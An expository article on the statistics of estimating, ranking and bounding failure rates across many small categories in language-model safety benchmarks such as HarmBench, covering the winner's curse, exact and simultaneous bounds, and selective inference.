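# Estimating, ranking and bounding failure rates across many small categories

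## Many small categories, each with its own failure rate

Estimating many failure rates at once, each from a small sample, is an old problem in statistics that now arises in testing language models. Evaluators write test prompts, sort them into categories such as cybercrime, harassment or misinformation, run the model on every prompt and mark each reply as a pass or a failure. They can then publish a failure rate for each category beside the overall score. Developers use these rates to see which categories need work and how bad the worst one is. But when a rate is based on only ten or twenty prompts, luck in the choice of prompts can change it a lot, and a category may rank worst for that reason alone.

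An overall score is less noisy than category scores, but it averages over behaviours that may have little to do with one another. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined how 81 models did on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. Giving each model several scores instead of one clearly improved their predictions of withheld results. Copyright was the most distinct category, and models' estimated scores there correlated at only 0.34 to 0.64 with their scores in the other categories. They suggest this is probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. There is therefore good reason to estimate rates by category, although each estimate then rests on fewer prompts.

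The number of prompts per category varies widely. HarmBench is one of the safety benchmarks in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 400 prompts and 32,400 responses, one from each of 81 models to each prompt. Stewart and colleagues, whose strict scoring rule excluded two of the prompts, list seven subject categories: copyright (100 prompts), cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical and biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22). Other benchmarks have smaller categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has exactly ten prompts, written or collected, in each of 44 categories, to give equal coverage to topics that earlier datasets had neglected, such as self-harm. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, as Bowyer,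 Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

### Notation and a running example

Write $K$ for the number of categories. Category $i$ has $n_i$ prompts, and the model fails on $x_i$ of them. Its true failure rate $p_i$ is the probability that the model fails on a random prompt from everything that belongs in the category, including all the prompts that nobody wrote. The evaluators never see $p_i$. What they have is the direct estimate, the observed share of failures:

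$$\hat p_i = \frac{x_i}{n_i}.$$

The standard model for $x_i$ is the binomial distribution, which treats each prompt as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability $p_i$, independently of the other tosses:

$$\Pr(x_i = x) = \binom{n_i}{x}\, p_i^{x}\,(1-p_i)^{n_i-x}.$$

One toss has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $n_i$ of them divides that by $n_i$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

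The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the distance by which the direct estimate typically misses the true rate. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. (Independence fails when evaluators count several generations from one prompt as separate tests, since these share whatever makes the prompt easy or hard.)

Take an evaluation with 40 categories whose failure rates average 4%. Four of them will serve as examples throughout.

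| Category | Prompts | Failures | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The last column ranks B worst, but B's 20% rests on two failures. If the model had passed one of those two prompts, B's rate would be 10%, below A's. In an average category, with a true failure rate of 4%, the binomial formula gives about a 6% chance of two or more failures in ten prompts. If all 40 categories had ten prompts and that true rate, we would therefore expect two or three to look at least as bad as B. At the same true rate, the chance of six or more failures in 50 prompts, as in A, is only about 1.4%, so A's rate is harder to attribute to luck, even though it is lower. B may well have the higher true rate, but ten prompts are too few to show it.

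C had no failures in ten prompts, but its true failure rate could still be high. A model that failed on one prompt in five would pass ten in a row about 11% of the time, and one that failed on one in ten would do so about 35% of the time. The usual method for calculating an error bar replaces the unknown $p_i$ in the variance formula with the direct estimate. With $\hat p_i = 0$, this gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails in this category. Bowyer and colleagues identify this as one of the clearest failures of the method in small tests. D is the easy case. It has the most failures of the four categories, but its rate is only slightly above average, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

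### Sampling noise and real differences

The direct estimates in a table of categories differ from one another for two reasons. The model may really fail more often in some categories than in others; the variance of the true rates $p_i$ measures this, and its usual symbol is $\tau^2$. On top of that comes sampling noise, which would spread the estimates out even if every true rate were the same. If the number of prompts in a category has nothing to do with its true rate, the two add up:

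$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n_i}.$$

The variance on the left is taken over both categories and prompts, and $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over categories. Adding prompts shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

*All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) uses the same decomposition for measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in American homes. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was about 1.0 among homes within a county and about 0.7 among the true county averages. Some counties had only one measured home, and the most heavily sampled had 261. Noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance of the observed average in a county with one home (1.0 out of 1.49), but less than 1% in the county with 261. The same table can therefore contain some averages that are mostly noise and others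 with almost none, and readers can't tell which are which from the averages alone.

In the running example, a ten-prompt category with a true rate of 4% has a standard error of 6.2 points, and a 400-prompt category with the same rate has a standard error of 1 point. If the true rates differ by only two or three points, most of the spread among ten-prompt categories is noise, while the spread among 400-prompt categories is mostly real. HarmBench has categories between these sizes. Under the strict scoring of Stewart and colleagues, the 81 models together failed about 33% of the time. At that rate, the standard error for a single model is about 5 points on the 100 copyright prompts and 10 points on the 22 prompts for general harm.

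### Why the smallest categories fill both ends of the table

In a table sorted by raw failure rate, the small categories collect at the top and bottom. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives the classic example, a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The counties in the lowest and highest tenths are both mostly rural, in the Midwest, South and West, and often adjacent, so clean air and fresh food don't explain the low rates. Both groups have small populations, which makes their rates very sensitive to a single death. A county of 100 people with no kidney cancer deaths falls in the lowest tenth, and one death moves it to the highest.

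Gelman and Price put a formula to the effect. Let $\mu$ be the average of the true values, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single measurement within a county, and $c$ some threshold above $\mu$. If everything follows a normal distribution, a county with $n$ measurements has an observed average above $c$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls as $n$ grows. With the radon figures, and a threshold that catches a tenth of the counties on average, a county with one measured home has about a 20% chance of exceeding it and a county with 261 homes about 7%. They then simulated cancer rates for 3,082 counties, drawing each true rate without regard to population. The average county had 80,000 inhabitants; the counties in the top tenth by raw rate averaged 16,000. Since true rate and population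 were unrelated by construction, the whole of that gap is an artefact.

People have acted on such artefacts. Of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade scores, six of the 50 best were among the smallest 3%, where chance would put one or two, and results like this helped to persuade foundations that small schools teach better. But Wainer points out that nine of the 50 worst were also among the smallest. Small schools could be over-represented at both ends even if size had a real effect, but the trend line of score against enrolment is almost flat, which is evidence against one. In North Carolina, according to a comment by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005), the smallest tenth of schools won the state's top honours for improvement 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1%, and the worst schools were also small.

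The effect is especially crude in pass/fail tests, where a ten-prompt category can only score 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If its true rate is 4%, it scores 0% about two times in three and at least 10% the rest of the time. A 400-prompt category with the same true rate will score between 2% and 6% about 95% of the time. B and C, at opposite ends of the running example, could have the same true rate and differ only by luck. For the same reason, the highest raw rate in a table tends to exceed that category's true rate.

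### Intervals, priors and the size of an error

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole test, produces ranges containing the true rate 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the true rate lies in one particular range. A range with a 95% probability of containing the true rate is a 95% *credible interval*, and computing one requires a prior.

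A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses how plausible each was before the test. Bayes' rule reweights each rate by how probable the observed failures would be at that rate, which gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The average of the posterior is then $(x_i+1)/(n_i+2)$. For C, which had no failures, this is 1/12, or about 8%, twice the average of the 40 categories. The estimate is so high because the uniform prior treats a failure rate of 90% as just as plausible as one of 4%, which few people would do after seeing the other 39 categories.

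*Mean squared error* is the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over repetitions of the test. It equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, which is how far the estimate is too high or too low on average. The direct estimate has no bias, so all of its error comes from variance. *Rate Smoothing*, an online text, describes the alternative as accepting a small increase in bias for a large cut in variance. Suppose a ten-prompt category truly fails 7% of the time. The direct estimate has a mean squared error of 0.07 × 0.93 / 10, or 0.0065. An analyst who ignored the ten prompts and used the general average of 4% would miss by three points every time, for a squared error of 0.0009, about a seventh as much. If the category truly fails 20% of the time, the direct estimate's error is 0.016 and the general average's is 0.0256, so the direct estimate is better for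 a category this much worse than average.

### Two answers

One approach is to estimate each category from its own data alone and, where those data are thin, to widen the bounds or withhold the figure. Bowyer and colleagues take this view of benchmarks with sub-tasks. They argue that results from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution, so analysts should treat each sub-task separately and use methods that suit its small size. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the US government's health-survey agency, tells its staff to suppress any percentage with fewer than 30 people in the denominator. Staff also check the width of the interval around each percentage and replace unreliable figures with an asterisk, as the parent agency, CDC, explains in its notes to *Health, United States*. The 30-case minimum alone would remove B and C from the running example, along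 with two of HarmBench's seven categories and all of SORRY-Bench's.

The other position is to use the results from all 40 categories to help estimate each one. Survey statisticians developed this approach when they had to produce figures for a county from a survey designed to be accurate for a state. They call such a county, or any small subgroup of a population, a "small area". Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, describe the method as "borrowing strength" from similar areas. The final figure is a weighted average of the direct estimate and a more stable figure, such as the state average or a prediction from administrative records. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the same idea to language models at a finer level, using a statistical model that partially pools information across the individual prompts within a task.

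Borrowing information across categories also distorts rankings, by favouring large categories. When Gelman and Price ranked their simulated counties by posterior average instead of raw rate, the average population of the top tenth rose from 16,000 to 190,000, more than double that of a typical county. The method pulls a small county's rate so far toward the general average that the county seldom reaches the top.

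## Why the worst observed category looks worse than it is

Each direct estimate in a table of failure rates is unbiased, but the highest one tends to exceed its category's true rate because evaluators select it for being high. This selection favours categories with both a high true rate and an unlucky sample of prompts. The effect is usually called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item's value the most.

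### The proof

Pick any category $j$ before the test. The highest estimate in the table is at least as large as the estimate for $j$, whatever the results, so its expected value is at least as large too:

$$\operatorname{E}\left[\max_i \hat p_i\right] \ge \operatorname{E}[\hat p_j] = p_j.$$

This holds for every $j$, including the category with the highest true rate. Therefore

$$\operatorname{E}\left[\max_i \hat p_i\right] \ge \max_i p_i.$$

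On average, the highest observed failure rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. This follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), because the maximum is a convex function. The proof requires only that the estimates be unbiased, so the categories may differ in size and their results may be correlated.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the highest observed rate equals the highest true rate on average only if every category with the highest true rate is certain to have the highest observed rate. If one category truly fails 40% of the time, the others fail 4% of the time and each has 50 prompts, this condition very nearly holds, and the raw maximum needs no correction. The bias matters when several categories have true rates so close that luck can decide which one has the highest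 observed rate.

### Forty identical categories

Suppose that the model fails 4% of the time in all 40 categories and that each category has 50 prompts. No category is worse than any other, and the average number of failures is two. The probability that a given category has at most $m$ failures is

$$F(m) = \sum_{x=0}^{m} \binom{50}{x}\, 0.04^{x}\, 0.96^{50-x}.$$

The highest count in the table, $M$, is at most $m$ only if all 40 counts are. If the categories are independent, this has probability $F(m)^{40}$, so

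$$\Pr(M \ge m) = 1 - F(m-1)^{40}, \qquad \operatorname{E}[M] = \sum_{m \ge 1} \Pr(M \ge m).$$

| Failures in 50 prompts | Chance that a given category has at least this many | Chance that at least one of the 40 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 100% |
| 4 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 86.6% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 44.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The expected highest count is the sum of the last column, plus practically 1 each for one and two failures and a remainder of 0.001 for ten or more. This comes to 5.48 failures in 50 prompts, or about 11%, when the true rate is 4% in every category.

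In the running example, category A's top failure rate of 12% (six failures in 50 prompts) is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with A in particular. The result seemed hard to attribute to luck because a category with a true rate of 4% has six or more failures only 1.4% of the time, but that figure is for a category chosen before the test. In a table of 40 categories with a true rate of 4%, at least one will have six or more failures 44% of the time.

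The same calculation, repeated with different numbers of categories and of prompts per category, shows how the expected highest observed rate depends on both. The true rate is still 4% in every category.

| Prompts per category | 10 categories | 40 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| 50 | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| 400 | 5.6% | 6.3% |

B's 20% is slightly *below* what luck alone would put at the top of a table of 40 ten-prompt categories.

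A normal approximation explains the pattern. If all categories have the same true rate $p$ and the same number of prompts $n$, the gap between the expected maximum and $p$ is roughly

$$e_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $e_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.16 for 40 and 2.51 for 100, and never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. The gap therefore grows slowly with the number of categories and shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. For 40 categories of 50 prompts, the approximation gives 6 points and the exact calculation 7, since a binomial distribution with a low failure rate has a longer upper tail than a normal one.

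There is also a ceiling that holds for any distribution of errors. van Hasselt quotes it as

$$\text{bias} \le \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)}.$$

Here it comes to 17 points, more than double the actual bias, so it is of little use as a correction for pass/fail tests.

### Two different worst rates

Someone who asks how bad the worst category is may want the true rate of the category that came out worst, for instance to decide whether that category needs repair. Or they may want the highest true rate in the whole table, wherever it occurs, for instance to claim that no category exceeds some limit. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two targets for experiments in which a company tries several versions of a product and adopts the best. Their identity carries over to failure rates. If $w$ is the category with the highest observed rate,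 then

$$\hat p_w - p_w = \left(\hat p_w - \max_i p_i\right) + \left(\max_i p_i - p_w\right).$$

The left side is the raw maximum's error as an estimate of the reported category's true rate, and the first bracket is its error as an estimate of the highest true rate. The second bracket, which they call regret, is how far the reported category's true rate is below the highest true rate, so it can't be negative. On average, the raw maximum therefore overstates the reported category's true rate by at least as much as it overstates the highest true rate.

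The worst category's observed failure rate can be well above its true rate. If 39 categories have a true rate of 4% and one has a true rate of 10%, with 50 prompts in each, the highest observed rate averages 12.3%, about two points above the highest true rate. With ties broken at random, the 10% category ranks first only 39% of the time, so developers who work on the top-ranked category would usually be fixing the wrong one. The true rate of the top-ranked category averages 6.4%, about six points below its observed rate.

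Small categories make such mistakes more likely. A category with a true failure rate of 5%, the rate observed in D, has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of showing no failures in ten prompts.

No formula can estimate the highest true rate without bias in every case. Van Hasselt cites proofs for normal distributions and several others. For pass/fail counts, the expected value of anything computed from the counts is a polynomial in the true rates. Polynomials are smooth, but the maximum of the true rates has a kink wherever two categories tie for the highest rate, so the expected value can't equal the maximum everywhere.

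Evaluators can split the prompts, using one half to find the worst category and the other half to estimate its rate. The second half plays no part in the choice, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen category. As an estimate of the highest true rate, it is too low on average, because the chosen category may not be the worst one. Van Hasselt proves the same for cross-validation, which repeats the split and averages the results, and he finds cases where this downward bias is larger than the upward bias of the raw maximum. Splitting also leaves a ten-prompt category with only five prompts for each step. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no correction that was best in every case. A form of splitting had the least bias when the alternatives were nearly equal, and the uncorrected figure did best when they were far apart, but evaluators usually don't know which case they are in.

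### The same bias in measures of disparity

Algorithmic fairness researchers compare a model's error rates across demographic groups and often summarise the differences in one number. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) collected six such measures from papers, software and general statistics. Three depend on extremes: the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, the ratio of the two, and the largest distance of any group from the average. The other three use every group: the mean absolute distance from the average, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality.

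All six measures overstated the true disparity in simulations. Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, with true accuracies evenly spaced up to 90%, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. More groups also meant fewer people in each, so the simulation doesn't separate the two causes. If a model's true accuracy varies equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, with the same total number of people, all six measures would tend to make language look like the bigger problem.

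For the variance, they derive the size of the error exactly. Let $S^2$ be the sample variance of the observed rates and $\sigma_i^2$ the sampling variance of category $i$. Then

$$\operatorname{E}[S^2] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

The last term comes from the noise in $S^2$, which is the sum of the squared rates minus $K$ times the square of their mean, all divided by $K-1$. Noise adds $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ to the sum of squares and $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ to the part subtracted. Dividing the difference, $\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, by $K-1$ gives the last term. With 40 identical categories of 50 prompts, the first term is zero and the last corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is entirely due to noise.

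The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the noise term, as William Cochran proposed in 1954, and to report zero if the result is negative. Lum and colleagues estimate each $\sigma_i^2$ by $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/n_i$. On average, this estimate is too small by a fraction $1/n_i$, which hardly matters with 50 prompts (2%) but reaches 10% with ten prompts.

Putting an error bar on the corrected figure turned out to be harder. The usual tool is the bootstrap: draw $n_i$ results at random, with replacement, from the $n_i$ observed in each category, recompute the figure, repeat this many times, and take the range of the middle 95%. But the observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise, and resampling adds another. A resampled rate $\hat p_i^*$ has variance

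$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i^*) = \frac{2p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i} - \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i^2},$$

almost twice that of the original estimate. Subtracting the noise once leaves the second round in. The *double-corrected* estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts the whole amount in each resample, with $\hat p_i^*$ in place of the unknown $p_i$. They tested it on 100 groups, 1,000 times in each of four settings, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

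| True accuracy | Group size | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in all groups | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% in all groups | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the first two rows mean that an analyst using the ordinary bootstrap would have found a disparity every time, even though the true variance was zero.

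They then applied the method to the Adult Income dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups varied greatly in size, and the oldest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or roughly 15 people. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier identifies correctly, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The correction removes the apparent proof that the classifier treats the groups unequally, but it doesn't establish that the classifier treats them equally, since a real disparity could go unnoticed with so few people in some groups.

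The double correction works for the spread of the rates, which Lum and colleagues measured with the variance because its bias has a simple formula. The bias of the highest rate has no such formula, so it cannot be subtracted in the same way. An estimate of the true spread still helps indirectly, because shrinkage methods use it to set how far to pull a high rate toward the average.

### Worst-group accuracy as groups multiply

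A common measure of fairness in image classification is accuracy in the group the classifier handles worst. To study it, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, redrew photographs in styles such as "cloud" or "Chinese art". Each combination of subject and style is a group, so two subjects in two styles give four groups, and eight subjects in eight styles give 64. On a dataset of textures, worst-group accuracy was 54% with four groups, 33% with 16 and 4% with 64, for one training method whose settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. On some of the smaller datasets, it fell to nearly zero even though accuracy over all groups stayed relatively high.

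They explain part of the fall by the statistics of minimums. If the accuracies of $G$ groups are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they put the expected lowest at

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln G}.$$

This approximation assumes normally distributed scores, and it overstates the drop at these sizes. For 64 groups, it gives 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, but the exact value is about 2.3.

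More importantly, $\sigma$ here mixes sampling noise with real differences between groups. With more groups, one of them is more likely to be truly hard, and a lower minimum is then correct. The experiment also makes the task harder as it adds groups, since the classifier has to choose among eight subjects instead of two. The fall isn't universal either, since the figures on bird images were 84%, 94% and 84%. The results are good evidence that worst-group accuracies from tables of different sizes aren't comparable, but they don't measure how much of the fall is selection bias.

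Mussard and colleagues propose choosing a model's training settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, which varies less than the accuracy of the single worst. With 64 groups, this raised worst-group accuracy on test images by one to ten points in five of six datasets, although the smallest gain is within the error bars. The average is a better way to choose settings, but as an estimate it is still too pessimistic, for the same reason as the minimum.

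### Whether evaluation tools correct for it

In 2022, Lum and colleagues found that two of the fairness tools they reviewed, Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, gave no measure of uncertainty for their disparity figures. Fairlearn has since added bootstrapping in version 0.10.0. Its guide, *Confidence Interval Estimation*, explains how to compute intervals for each group and for summaries such as the lowest group score. It warns that small groups are noisy but describes no correction for selection. The inequality at the start of this section also applies to resampling, with the observed rates taking the place of the true ones. The highest rate in a resample is, on average, at least as high as the highest observed rate, which was already too high. A plain bootstrap interval for the worst group therefore tends to be too high.

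Tools for testing language models make it easy to produce a table of results by category. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a grouping function in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, that computes a metric for each category and one for the whole. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator computes a bootstrap interval for the score and automatically reports accuracy by category. Both tools calculate each category's figure separately, so the worst figure carries the full bias. Inspect also offers clustered standard errors, according to UK AISI's *Scoring*, but these account for related prompts and don't correct this bias.

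Some published methods account for the selection. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) summarises work by Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap to bound performance for many subpopulations at once. Such bounds remain valid for whichever group turns out worst.

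## The case for judging each category on its own data

Statisticians who keep categories separate want each category's figure to depend only on how the model did in that category. Suppose evaluators add ten categories of trivial prompts that the model always passes. The model hasn't changed, so its published failure rate for cybercrime shouldn't either. But a method that pulls every estimate toward the overall average would usually change it, because the new categories lower the average.

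Pooling also requires a judgement about how much can be inferred about one category from another. On HarmBench, models' scores for copyright were only loosely related to their scores in other categories. Someone who needs to know whether a model helps with chemical weapons may not want the answer to depend on how it handles copyrighted texts.

Separate estimation needs no such judgement, because its guarantees require only that the prompts be drawn at random from their category and that their results be independent. Benchmarks written by a handful of people may not meet even these conditions, but pooled estimates usually depend on them too.

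### Exact bounds for one category

To find an upper bound on a failure rate, try higher and higher rates until a result as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. For $x_i$ failures in $n_i$ prompts, this is the rate $U$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x_i} \binom{n_i}{k}\, U^{k}\,(1-U)^{n_i-k} = \alpha,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% bound. Statisticians call it the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. It falls below the true rate only when the model has had a run of luck that has at most a 5% chance at that true rate. Since the calculation uses the binomial distribution itself, the guarantee holds for ten prompts as well as for 400.

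With no failures, only the term for $k=0$ remains, and the equation has a simple solution:

$$(1-U)^{n_i} = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n_i}.$$

For category C, with no failures in ten prompts, this gives

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} = 1 - 0.741 = 0.259.$$

C's true failure rate could therefore be as high as 26%. For larger categories, the zero-failure bound is roughly $3/n_i$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a rate is below 5% takes 59 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

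The exact upper bound is often more cautious than its stated confidence level requires. With ten prompts it is never below 26%, so it always holds for a category whose true failure rate is lower than that.

### Bounds for all 40 categories at once

If evaluators compute a separate 95% bound for each of 40 categories, up to two of the bounds will be too low on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error among the categories. Each bound gets an error probability of $0.05/40 = 0.00125$, and the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum:

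$$\Pr(\text{some bound fails}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{40} \Pr(\text{bound } i \text{ fails}) \le 40 \times 0.00125 = 0.05.$$

The inequality holds however the categories' results are related. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out, the correction needs no assumptions beyond a valid interval for each candidate. C's bound becomes

$$U = 1 - 0.00125^{1/10} = 1 - 0.5125 = 0.4875,$$

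or 49%. If the categories are independent, evaluators can use the slightly larger error probability $1 - 0.95^{1/40} = 0.00128$, known as the Šidák correction, but this lowers C's bound by only about a tenth of a point.

| Category | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound, one category | 95% upper bound, all 40 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 50 | 12% | 22% | 32% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 20% | 51% | 71% |
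| C | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% | 49% |
| D | 20 of 400 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The corrected zero-failure bound depends less on the number of categories than on the number of prompts in each. It is roughly $\ln(K/\alpha)/n_i$, which is $6.7/n_i$ for 40 categories and $9/n_i$ for 400. Having ten times as many categories therefore raises the bound by about a third, while having ten times as many prompts in a category cuts its bound by about nine-tenths.

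Some claims don't need the correction. One example is a single limit that no category's true rate exceeds. The test results don't affect which category has the highest true rate, so that category's uncorrected bound has at least a 95% chance of holding. The largest of the 40 uncorrected bounds is at least as high, so it is a valid 95% limit for the whole table. If B has the highest uncorrected bound, the limit is 51% instead of 71%.

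The correction is necessary when someone picks out a category because of its results. A developer who notices that C had no failures and then announces that the model is safe in C should quote 49%. Selecting the category with the highest observed rate pushes its estimate up, so only the lower end of its interval needs correcting if the categories are independent, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*.

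Evaluators need a lower bound to show that a category really is bad. It is calculated like the upper bound, but with the chance of at least $x_i$ failures instead of at most $x_i$. For A, the lower bound is 5.4% without correction and 2.4% with it. Evaluators could therefore conclude that A is worse than the 4% average if they had chosen it in advance, but not if they chose it because of its six failures.

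### Intervals for the category that came out worst

The Bonferroni correction guards against errors in statements about all 40 categories, which seems wasteful if the evaluators only want to discuss the worst one. Statisticians have developed several narrower methods for this case, with different guarantees.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, distinguish between marginal and conditional guarantees. With a marginal guarantee, the interval for the worst category is right 95% of the time over many repetitions of the test, whichever category comes out worst each time. With a conditional guarantee, the interval is right 95% of the time even among only the repetitions in which, say, cybercrime comes out worst. Conditional guarantees imply marginal ones, but not the reverse. A company that monitors the worst rate in each release, whatever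 the category, may need only a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee is more relevant to developers who are about to retrain a model because cybercrime came out worst.

The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed conditional intervals for this problem in *Inference on Winners* (2024). The idea is that the worst category's observed rate must have been above the runner-up's, or it wouldn't have been the worst. The right comparison is therefore with the part of the normal distribution above the runner-up. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives the resulting lower bound for independent estimates. Measure everything in standard errors, and let $X_w$ be the highest observed rate and $X_r$ the second highest. The lower bound is the true rate $\mu$ at which

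$$\frac{1-\Phi(X_w-\mu)}{1-\Phi(X_r-\mu)} = \alpha.$$

The numerator is the chance of a result as high as the one observed, and the denominator is the chance of any result above the runner-up's. If the runner-up is far behind, the denominator is nearly 1 and the bound is the ordinary one, 1.6 standard errors below the observed rate. If the two are close, the ratio is near 1 for any plausible $\mu$, and only an extremely low $\mu$ brings it down to 0.05. In the far tail of the normal distribution, the ratio is about $e^{-dg}$, where $g$ is the gap between the leaders and $d$ is the distance down to the bound, both in standard errors. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $d \approx 3/g$. With a gap of a tenth of a standard error, the bound is about 30 standard errors below the observed rate, which for a failure rate means zero.

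This also explains why conditional intervals have infinite expected length in common selection problems, a result by Kivaranovic and Leeb that Zrnic and Fithian cite. Gaps close to zero are common enough that the average of $3/g$ is infinite.

The *hybrid* interval, also by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, limits how far the conditional interval can extend. It uses a small part of the permitted error, often a tenth, to compute simultaneous bounds for all categories. It then computes the conditional interval with the added condition that the simultaneous bound for the worst category is right. The result can't extend beyond that bound, and its guarantee is marginal, not conditional.

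The table compares the methods for 40 categories with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. Each figure is the distance, in standard errors, from the highest observed rate down to its 95% lower bound.

| Gap between the two worst categories | Bonferroni | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
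| 0.1 | 3.0 | 30 | 3.7 |

The hybrid is much better than Bonferroni when one category stands out and somewhat worse when the leaders are close. A cruder method splits the permitted error between the conditional and simultaneous bounds and reports the better of the two. Sood proves that the hybrid always beats this method but argues that the improvement can't be large. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, hybrid intervals were more stable than those from resampling methods but wider than necessary.

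Bakshi and colleagues shorten conditional intervals by adding randomness to the selection. Their procedure usually picks the candidate with the highest estimate but sometimes picks a close rival, with probabilities that depend on how far apart the estimates are. The analyst sets the acceptable loss in selection quality, and the procedure calculates how much randomness that allows. Because the selection uses less of the information in the data, more remains for the estimate. In their example with normal data, ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs (496% longer). The drawback for a safety evaluation is that the report may name a category as the worst when another had a higher observed rate.

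Zrnic and Fithian keep the simultaneous approach but try to correct only for categories that had a real chance of coming out worst. Their *locally simultaneous inference* uses a small part of the permitted error to rule out the other categories, then corrects for those that remain. Their later method, the *zoom correction*, does not divide the permitted error into two steps. It tests every possible set of true rates, allowing wide margins for categories with rates far below the highest and using nearly all the permitted error on the close contenders. When one category's rate is far above the rest, the interval approaches the uncorrected one. The interval is also valid for the highest true rate in the table, whichever category has it.

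On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two language models, the zoom correction reduced the set of models that might have the best win rate from nine to six. But it would do little for a typical table of failure rates. If 40 categories have 50 prompts each and true rates near 4%, the standard error is 2.8 points and the two-sided Bonferroni margin is about 9 points. For the version that assumes nothing about dependence, Zrnic and Fithian show that the lower end of the interval improves only if some category is more than four margins (36 points) below the worst, and the upper end only if some category is more than two margins (18 points) below it. If the worst category has a rate of 12%, no category can be that far below it, so the correction gives the same interval as Bonferroni. Locally simultaneous inference also starts to drop categories only when they are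 about four margins below the worst.

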